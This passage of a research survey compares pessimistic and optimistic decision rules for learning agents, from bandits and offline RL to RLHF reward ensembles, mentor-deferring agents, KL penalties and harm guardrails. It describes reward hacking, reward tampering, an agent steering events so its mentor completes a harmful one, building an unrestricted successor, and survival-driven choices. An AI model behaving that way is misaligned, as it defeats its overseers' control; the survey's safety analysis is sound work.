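average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of trials so far and n is the number of times that action has been tried. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains that the added term treats less-tried actions as more uncertain, and thus plausibly better. Because ln t keeps rising, the learner eventually retries a neglected action. With a fixed 95% limit, a run of bad luck could make the robot abandon the best route permanently.

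For two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.1, UCB1's regret is at most about 80 × ln t. This limit is about 1,100 after a million trials, compared with a regret of 100,000 for a learner that always chose the worse action. A second million trials would raise the limit by only about 55. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the difference. With A actions and T trials, regret is at most on the order of √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten actions and a million trials, this is about 3,200, or 0.003 per trial.

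These guarantees hold only if the learner gets many trials, and if the loss in each trial is limited and doesn't affect later trials. A robot with ten trips left before the snow has little reason to spend them all checking the track.

### When the learner can't check

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must choose a policy using a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, without trying any actions itself. If it overrates an action, it gets no new evidence to correct the mistake before it acts on the policy.

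A learner that chooses the action with the highest average is also likely to overrate it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider a case in which every action's true value is zero. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest has the largest upward error, and it often belongs to an action with very little data.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a best action that always gives a reward of 0.5, and inferior actions that give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If ten inferior actions appear once each in the data, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gave 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will then choose an inferior action, expecting 1 but getting 0.25 on average. A pessimistic learner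 using the 95% limits gives an action that succeeded on its only trial a lower limit of −0.22, so it chooses the best action as long as that action appears at least three times in the data.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For any dataset size of 500 or more records, Rashidinejad and colleagues can construct a case in which choosing the action with the highest average reward leads to an expected loss of almost 0.3, even though about nine-tenths of the records are of the best action.

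A short argument shows what pessimism guarantees for a single choice, provided that the true values lie within the margins:

1. The chosen action is worth at least its lower limit.
2. That limit is at least as high as the best action's, or the agent would have chosen the best action instead.
3. The best action's lower limit is at most two margins below its true value, because the estimate may be one margin too low and the agent then subtracts another.

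The agent therefore loses at most twice the best action's margin, however uncertain the other actions are. If the road is the better route, the robot loses at most 0.24. If the track is better, the limit is 1.22, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm subtracts the same uncertainty margin from its value estimates that an optimistic learner would add. It falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of these margins along the path that policy would take. If the dataset covers that path well, and rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes.

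Rashidinejad and colleagues summarize coverage in one number, C*. For a single choice, C* can be one divided by the best action's share of the data. For a sequence, it is the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a given situation to how often the data contain that action in that situation. In the single-choice case, the expected loss is at most of the order of √(C*/N) for N records, leaving out logarithms. With 100,000 records, √(C*/N) is 0.01 if the best action makes up a tenth of the data and 0.1 if it makes up a thousandth. If the best action never appears, there is no such guarantee, but the pessimist will still do nearly as well as any action the data cover.

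Pessimism can keep an agent close to the behaviour in its data even when its reward is wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on many benchmarks, offline learners behaved well and safely after training with rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true ones. It attributes this to pessimism combined with data that mostly recorded sensible behaviour. Pessimism would not similarly protect an agent trained only on records of reckless driving, because reckless driving would be familiar to it.

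### Where pessimism has no advantage

The case for pessimism on fixed data is weaker than these guarantees suggest. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that optimistic, pessimistic and neutral rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case loss. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also suggests that pessimism has no major worst-case advantage.

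Whether pessimism or optimism works better depends on what the dataset contains. If the robot has long records for a good route and almost none for the bad ones, a pessimist takes the good route and an optimist may take a bad one. The optimist does better if the long records cover every bad route and there are almost none for the good ones. Xiao and colleagues consider the first situation more common, because optimism needs the records to rule out every worse action. When they picked at random which of ten actions had long records, pessimism had a better guarantee than optimism at least 90% of the time. With two actions, that lower bound fell to 50%.

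Pessimism doesn't always offer the best available guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the best action makes up more than half of the data, copying the most common action reduces the expected loss much faster than pessimism does as the data grow. Copying fails completely when the best action is rarer, and no single setting of the pessimist's margin is ideal in both cases.

An expected utility maximiser that trusts its initial beliefs has no reason to add or subtract a margin at all. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, if we judge rules by their average performance under those beliefs, none beats choosing the action with the highest expected reward given the data. Such an agent can still be wary of the track. Suppose its initial opinion of any route counts for as much as ten trips:

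| Initial opinion of any route | Estimate for the road | Estimate for the track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | Road |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.70 | Track |

The four real trips barely change the learner's estimate of the track, so it avoids the track only if it started out expecting routes to be mediocre.

### Searching for answers that score well

Developers of language models face a version of the fixed-data problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model was trained on a limited set of comparisons, it overrates some answers, and the language model learns to give those too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

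One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 3, and another answer 6 from each:

- The mean favours the first answer, 7 to 6.
- The worst case favours the second, 6 to 3.
- The mean minus half the variance also favours the second, 6 to 3.

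In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive both optimistic and pessimistic scores from the same distribution of possible rewards. If the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is:

μ ± σ²/(2β)

An answer's score can be its mean reward plus or minus the variance divided by 2β, where β controls how strongly training keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. The plus sign favours uncertain answers and comes from averaging over the possible rewards in a formula that gives high ones extra weight. The minus sign lowers their scores and comes from assuming that an adversary chooses the reward distribution, with a penalty for departing from the believed one. Either sign can be derived, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which to use. For example, when β is 2, an answer with a mean reward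 of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 6 with the plus sign and 4 with the minus sign.

None of these combinations helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found five kinds of reward hack that persisted because every member of the ensemble scored them highly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proved that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, it gets the same scores as an answer that is actually two points better. In one of the paper's tests, the errors were so strongly correlated that four judges were worth only about one and a half independent ones.

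They also had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The worst-case rule and the penalty for disagreement each gave one 10.8% of the time, a difference well within chance. A weak language model wrote the answers, so most problems had no correct answer among the 32, and the result may not hold for stronger models.

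Another approach measures how unfamiliar an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is usually larger on unusual answers. Researchers have long added such errors to an agent's reward to encourage it to explore, a technique they call curiosity. Yu and colleagues subtracted them instead. They generated up to 512 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with all 512.

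| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty helped in every test, although the network had trained only on school mathematics. But accuracy with the combined score still fell on the two harder tests, where ignoring the reward model worked better. Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to correctness. In one example, the penalty lowered the ranking of a wrong answer, probably because the answer wasn't in the required format. The penalty might also lower the ranking of a correct answer in an unusual format.

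A learner can also be too pessimistic. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) presents a pessimistic method for choosing among answers that, unlike picking the highest-scoring answer, doesn't get worse as the number of answers grows. Yu and colleagues call it overly conservative in practice because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including good ones.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to the answers it would otherwise score highest, while still fitting the human comparisons. On a summarisation task, the share of chosen summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. A language model trained on these scores performed well even though its answers differed greatly from those in the dataset, so an agent can be pessimistic about rewards without staying close to the data.

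### Mistakes that end the learning

The argument for optimism assumed that the robot could always return to the road. If the unfamiliar route is the footbridge from the start of this report, crossing it may destroy the robot before it can learn from the mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with a seemingly modest guarantee. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from the situation it has reached. The guarantee doesn't require the agent to avoid traps, since an agent in a pit counts as optimal if no action could get it out.

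They proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses any real opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever. It has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has crossed the bridge nine times and then stops. In some possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but a tenth crossing would bring perfect rewards forever. An agent that never crosses again fails in that environment, so it can't have the guarantee.
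2. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving all of them shrinks to zero. With a risk of one in a thousand per crossing, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

UCB1 has the same habit in its simpler setting, because its rising upper limits eventually bring every action back for another trial.

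The theorem does not apply to an agent that accepts it may never find the best policy. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though this meant he might be missing a great deal.

A Bayesian expected utility maximiser can make the same choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. How soon such an agent gives up depends on its initial beliefs, so one that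 began optimistic about the bridge might still cross it too often.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a trusted person. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but it avoids reckless experiments only if the mentor does.

### Enlarging a known safe set

Other methods let an agent explore on its own, but only by starting from actions it has good reason to think are safe. The agent measures how safe those actions are, works out which similar actions must also be safe, and tries those next.

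Suppose the robot knows that the footbridge can carry a 10-kilogram load, and that the bridge breaks when the strain reaches 1. After some crossings, the upper limit for the strain at 10 kilograms is 0.35. If each extra kilogram adds at most 0.05, any load under 23 kilograms is safe. The robot tries 22 kilograms and finds an upper limit of 0.6, which extends the safe range to just under 30 kilograms.

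*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of rule to choose targets for a learned policy. It adds a target to the safe set only if the upper bound on a nearby target's harm, plus an allowance for the distance between the two, stays within the permitted level. It then chooses optimistically within that set, so it treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous when judging safety but as promising when judging reward.

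The allowance for distance has to come from outside the data. If each extra kilogram could add 0.1 to the strain instead of 0.05, a 22-kilogram load might bring the strain to 1.55, and the robot would break the bridge despite following its rule. Many of these methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from nearby measurements. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) notes that its safe set can grow as intended only if the settings for how quickly safety varies between points are right.

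*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) presents a method designed to keep a system within its limits at every future step, with at least a probability that the user chooses. The method requires a model of how the unknown part of the system can vary and a starting point inside a region already certified as safe.

The agents in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem lack this kind of knowledge. They can't rule out any environment that a computer could simulate, including one in which a bridge that has held 22 kilograms collapses under 23. Even with sound assumptions, a method that expands from known safe actions to neighbouring ones will miss a good option if it can be reached only through dangerous ones.

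## Does planning for the worst case restrain an agent?

An agent that can't rule out a hidden trap can plan as if there were one. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that does this in almost any environment, including those where no situation repeats. It compares whole world-models and plans for the worst of them, whereas pessimistic offline learning methods subtract a margin from each estimate.

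The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. For each policy π, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model ν that it has kept. It then follows the policy for which this figure is highest:

max over π of [min over kept ν of V(π, ν)]

V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if ν is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less.

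Suppose the robot at the mountain hut has four world-models of the footbridge, and the road is worth 0.6 in all of them.

| World-model | Probability | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| It is slippery | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| It is rotten in the middle | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| It collapses at the first step | 0.01 | 0 |

Crossing is worth 0.83 on average, so an expected utility maximiser crosses. With β at 0.9, the pessimist keeps the first two models, finds a worst case of 0.7 and also crosses. With β at 0.97, the pessimist keeps the third model as well, which lowers the worst case to 0.1, so it takes the road instead.

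### When the agent calls its mentor

An agent this wary would learn little on its own. Like the mentored agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed, it can therefore let a mentor choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to its beliefs. It works out X, the value of following that mentor in that world, and compares it with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It also draws a random positive number Z, and it defers to the mentor if:

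X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

If the road gives Y = 0.6, a mentor who would cross a sound bridge gives X = 0.9, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It defers because the mentor may know a better route or because it can't find any policy with a worst case above zero, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because a person knows its goal.

Cohen and Hutter proved three main results:

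- The agent's expected reward at least approaches the mentor's. With probability 1, the lower limit of V(agent) − V(mentor) is zero or more as time goes on.
- The probability of deferring at step t approaches zero as t grows.
- For an event E that has never happened, the chance that the agent ever causes it before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true world-model, and c is its initial probability for a "trapped" world, divided by w. The trapped world is identical to the true one except that reward is zero forever once E has happened.

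The proof has five steps:

1. Until E happens, the true world and the trapped world produce the same observations. No evidence can separate them, so the trapped world always has c times the probability of the true one.
2. The agent's probability for the truth seldom collapses. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of w is at most 1%, and the same holds for any other fraction.
3. The models that the agent discards have a total probability below 1 − β. It therefore keeps the trapped world as long as that world's probability stays above 1 − β. By the first two steps, the chance that this ever fails is at most (1 − β)/(c·w).
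4. While the agent keeps the trapped world, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst case of zero.
5. If another policy has a worst case above zero, the agent follows that one. Otherwise Y is zero, and it calls the mentor.

The second step is like betting on a share whose price is one divided by the probability the agent assigns to the truth. On average this price never rises, so nobody can expect to profit by buying the share and waiting for its price to rise a hundredfold. The price can therefore rise that much at most 1% of the time, because otherwise the plan would make money on average.

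The bound can require a β very close to 1. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first would help, because the agent would learn more about the true world. If this raised w to one half, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

### Why a new event is never worth causing

Instrumental convergence holds that a second robot would be useful for almost any goal. To the pessimistic agent, building one for the first time could be followed by zero reward forever, so it can't serve any purpose. Cohen and Hutter's corollary "Change is useless" states that, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), an event that has never happened has no instrumental use to the agent.

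The restraint can also cover gradual acquisition, because "the robot has felled half the forest" is an event even if each felling is routine. But the theorem applies to harmless events that have never happened before as well as harmful ones. "The robot has stacked its thousandth log" is also an event, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot may stop at 999 until its mentor stacks the next one.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism would discourage tampering with reward. In the earlier example, an agent doesn't know whether its reward comes from the number on a box or from the camera that reads it. Suppose honest work is worth 0.6 either way, controlling the camera is worth 1 if the camera counts, and testing which one counts lowers the agent's value by 0.01. If the two explanations are equally likely, an expected utility maximiser gets 0.79 on average by testing and then doing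 whatever is worth most. A pessimist judges testing by its worst case, which is 0.59 if the box counts, so it keeps working for 0.6. They don't consider this argument settled, and recommend taking the worry about tampering more seriously than the reassurance.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem relies on four conditions:

- The agent's world-models must include the truth and the trapped version of it. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program could run within set limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to recognise the event within those limits, but nobody has to foresee or describe it.
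- Zero must be the worst reward the agent can imagine, and its actual rewards must stay above some positive number.
- The mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem permits any event that the mentor causes.
- Someone must be able to perform the computation. For a large class of models nobody can, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a guide for practical approximations.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, but it can still behave differently overall. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, an average of 0.75. The agent has to match this average from every point onwards. Alternating tails and heads would fall short, because later rewards count for less and the expected value just before each tails would be slightly below 0.75. The agent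 therefore chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

More heads are better here because they bring more reward. But suppose the event E is that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin isn't fair. E is certain to happen eventually under the agent's policy, though a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to complete it. The agent can bring the tally just short of the threshold and then defer, so that the mentor's next fair toss completes E. A mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might therefore cause one from a situation the agent created.

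### Where zero lies on the scale of rewards

The requirement that zero be the worst reward matters because an agent's attitude to its own survival can depend on it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat death as the end of an agent's observations, an event to which the agent's world-model can assign some probability. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected reward, death is equivalent to receiving zero reward for ever.

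Adding the same constant to every reward usually doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it does, because the value of death stays at zero while the value of everything else shifts. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

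*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of how large the effect can be. A safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A perilous action gives 2, but has an even chance of ending everything, including the agent, before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by a half, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is then worth 1, and always taking the perilous action is worth 2/3. If 2.5 is subtracted from both rewards, playing safe is worth −1.5 and the perilous action about −0.17, so the agent prefers the action that may end it.

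Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, instead of as death. The change of scale does not affect an agent that fills this gap with the worst possible reward. When every reward falls by 2.5, the worst one does too, so playing safe remains the better choice.

Survival can also make an agent overconfident. Martin and colleagues show that an agent learning about a risky environment becomes more confident that it is safe with each danger it survives, because it never observes its own death.

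*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) deliberately uses the scale of rewards to make an agent cautious. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. With L at 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover.

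Unlike the 2020 agent, this one maximises expected reward whenever it acts for itself, so its caution comes from the rewards it thinks possible rather than from a rule about worst cases. An agent whose usual rewards were near the bottom of the range it thinks possible would therefore have little to lose by trying something new.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for a given new event, their agent never causes that event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. They also give a rate of learning, which the 2020 paper lacked. Over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3).

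Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is also uncomputable and avoids harmless novelty. They note that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions, which is the difficulty in the coin example. They add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop the successor.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models use another method to prevent strange behaviour. While training a model to earn reward, they penalise it for departing from a base model that has learned to predict human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty may fail because the base model only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to things they would never do.

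The argument uses the same kind of construction as the trapped world. Any model of human behaviour can be altered so that people act normally until a simple new event E, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until E happens, the altered model fits the data as well as the original, so an open-minded Bayesian imitator can't rule it out. If the altered model has a probability of one in a million, an agent that switches to this behaviour after E departs from the imitator by at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14 nats, over its whole life.

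KL divergence, the usual measure of such departures, is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the agent's behaviour is under its own policy than under the base model. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A total limit of 14 nats would therefore permit near-maximal reward-seeking after E, even if no human would behave that way. More training data helps little. It makes the remaining unprecedented events more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

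They looked for a similar weakness in Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and earned reward when another copy, playing a student, replied with positive sentiment. They allowed the teacher to depart from the base model by 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. The first few silences used most of the allowance, because after them the base model also gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared conversations, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

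An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour about 22,000 times less likely under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. The experiment tests only part of the theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the teacher didn't wait for an unprecedented event. But it does show that a limit on the total departure from the base model can permit a lasting change in behaviour once the agent has used some of its allowance to make the switch.

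Their remedy applies worst-case reasoning to the imitator. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cross the footbridge | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.9, so the imitator has a 0.1 probability of asking for help. If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, the imitator gives zero probability to any action that the human would never take. An agent that stays within a finite KL divergence of the imitator will never take such an action either. The probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time, but Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator.

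### A ceiling on the chance of harm

Worst-case reasoning can also screen the actions that another system proposes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. But the true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare planning for the worst case to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. A majority vote could overrule the one member who is right. The committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as that member's, so it is a safe upper limit.

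Since theories are not equally probable, a theory counts as plausible only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and the chance of harm from an action under each is 0.1%, 1%, 30% and 90%, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 4.6%.

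| α | Plausible theories | Highest estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First two | 1% |
| 0.05 | First three | 30% |
| 0.01 | All four | 90% |

With α at 0.1, the estimate meant to be cautious is lower than the average. The guarantee that the limit holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ requires a much smaller α, below δ times the initial probability of the true theory. If that initial probability is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

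Bengio and colleagues tested such guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action earned a reward, but too high a reward caused an explosion, so the highest-reward actions were also the most dangerous. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better on safety and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list limiting the overcaution seen at low α as an open problem. In an earlier experiment, which Cohen and Hutter cite, Gaskett also found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

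### When doing nothing has the worst outcome

In the examples so far, the agent has had a safe alternative, such as the road, a mentor or rejecting the action. Suppose instead that the robot finds the woodpile smouldering. It can either wait or drag out the hot logs, which will damage some of them.

| | The fire is dying out | The fire is spreading | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag the logs out | −5 | −20 | −20 |
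| Wait | 0 | −100 | −100 |

If the chance that the fire is spreading is 1%, dragging the logs out has an expected utility of −5.15 and waiting has −1. An expected utility maximiser waits, and would act only if the chance were above about 6%. A pessimist that still considers the spreading fire plausible acts at once. If dragging the logs could also set the forest alight, so that its worst case was −100 too, the pessimist would have no reason to prefer either option. If the worst case of dragging them was −150, the pessimist would wait.

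Pessimism can also make an agent acquisitive. Suppose a reservoir would reduce the loss from a spreading fire from 100 units of utility to 20. If the risk of such a fire is 1%, an expected utility maximiser would give up at most 0.8 units for the reservoir. A pessimist whose only other option was to wait would give up to 80, because it doesn't multiply the benefit by the probability of a fire. The same reasoning could justify a firebreak through the forest or a stockpile of pumps, if each improved the worst case.

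Cohen and Hutter's agent would not build the first reservoir itself if it was pessimistic enough to imagine that zero reward might follow. No worst case is lower than zero, so waiting could not look worse. If waiting also has a worst case of zero, the agent defers to its mentor. If waiting would bring a little reward before the fire spread, the agent might wait and defer only some of the time. With X at 0.6, Y at 0.1 and Z drawn as before, it would defer with a probability of 25% at each step. The mentor therefore handles much of the response to emergencies. Once the mentor has built a reservoir, the theorem no longer prevents the agent from building more, although it may still rule out some larger number.

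Other designs also depend on a safe fallback. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts on its own in familiar situations and otherwise asks a mentor. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, and proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would help.

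*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level if the system stayed silent. (Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.) The paper states openly that this rule assumes silence is the conservative choice. It says that the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence carries its own risk, and that a guardrail for an agent that acts needs a conservative default action to fall back on. For the robot beside the smouldering woodpile, that default might be to wake the owner.

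## Does uncertainty about other agents lead to taking first?

Other agents respond to an agent's preparations. A country that arms against a possible attack gives its neighbour a reason to arm too, whereas a farmer who stores grain against a bad year doesn't make the year any worse.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two sides that decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. If neither arms, both score 0. Suppose that arming costs a side 2, that being the only armed side brings a gain of 1, and that being the only unarmed side brings a loss of 6. One side's payoffs are then:

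| | The other side arms | The other side stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −2 | −1 |
| Stay unarmed | −6 | 0 |

A side that is sure the other will stay unarmed prefers to stay unarmed as well. If it thinks the other will arm with probability p, arming is worth (1 − p) − 2 and staying unarmed is worth −6p. It should therefore arm if p is above 1/5. In general, with a cost of c, a gain of μ from arming alone and a loss of d from being unarmed alone, it should arm if:

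p > (c − μ)/(d − μ)

A side may therefore arm even though it thinks the other will probably stay unarmed, and even though both would be better off if neither armed.

### How fear spreads

In the full model, each side knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Suppose each cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. A side with a cost below 1 is hostile, meaning it will arm whatever it expects the other to do, because the gain from being the only side armed exceeds the cost. One side in five is hostile. Facing a 20% chance of an armed opponent, every side with a cost below 2 will arm too, which brings the share of sides that arm to 40%. Facing a 40% chance, every side with a cost below 3 will arm. After two more steps of this reasoning, every side arms.

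Fear can spread even when hostile sides are rare. If the gain from arming alone is 0.1, only 2% of sides are hostile. The share that arms then rises to 4.4%, 7.1% and 10.4%, and reaches 100% after thirteen steps. If both costs were public, the 96% of pairs in which neither side is hostile could stay unarmed. When costs are private, every pair arms, so uncertainty about the other side makes these agents much more acquisitive.

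The spread of arming depends on a wide range of possible costs. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone must arm if, for every possible cost c, the share of sides with a cost below c is at least c/d. Suppose instead that 2% of sides are hostile and all the others have costs of at least 4. With a 2% chance of meeting a hostile side, only sides with costs below about 0.22 would arm, and none of the non-hostile sides has a cost that low. The other 98% can therefore stay unarmed, although they would still arm if they all expected each other to.

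### How talk can stop it

Every side wants the other to stay unarmed, so every side has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found a way for free and unenforceable messages to help. Each side announces "hawk" or "dove" before it decides, according to its cost of arming:

- Very tough sides, which have the lowest costs, say "dove" and then arm.
- Fairly tough sides say "hawk".
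- Normal sides, which have the highest costs, say "dove" and stay unarmed if the other side says "dove" too.

If both sides say "hawk," neither arms, because each has learned that the other isn't hostile. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove," both arm. Fairly tough sides are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other side's choice, and by saying it they learn what that choice will be. Because these sides don't say "dove," there is a gap in the range of costs among those that do, and fear can't spread across it.

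With arming costs from 0 to 5 and a gain of 0.1 from arming alone, talk can raise the chance that neither side arms from zero to about 55%. If the gain is 0.001, the chance rises to about 93%. The normal sides take a risk, since with a gain of 0.1 about one in five sides that claim to be doves is very tough and will arm. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who made a naval accord with Britain in 1935, as an example of an insincere dove. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty.

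If the advantage of striking first is so large that each side would attack even when sure that the other would not, talk doesn't help, because there is no misunderstanding to clear up.

### Sharing a pool of unknown size

Agents can also be unsure how much there is to take. In a standard experiment, five players privately request points from a common pool. If the requests total no more than the pool, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players know the smallest possible pool, a, and the largest, b, and every size in between is equally likely.

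If the other players request R in total, a request of r succeeds with probability (b − R − r)/(b − a) when R + r lies between a and b. The player's best request is (b − R)/2. If all five players reason this way, R is 4r and each requests b/6. When the range is narrow, they do better to split the smallest possible pool, a, and request a/5 each. Rapoport and Suleiman derived this equilibrium, a set of requests where no player gains by changing only their own, in *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* (1992).

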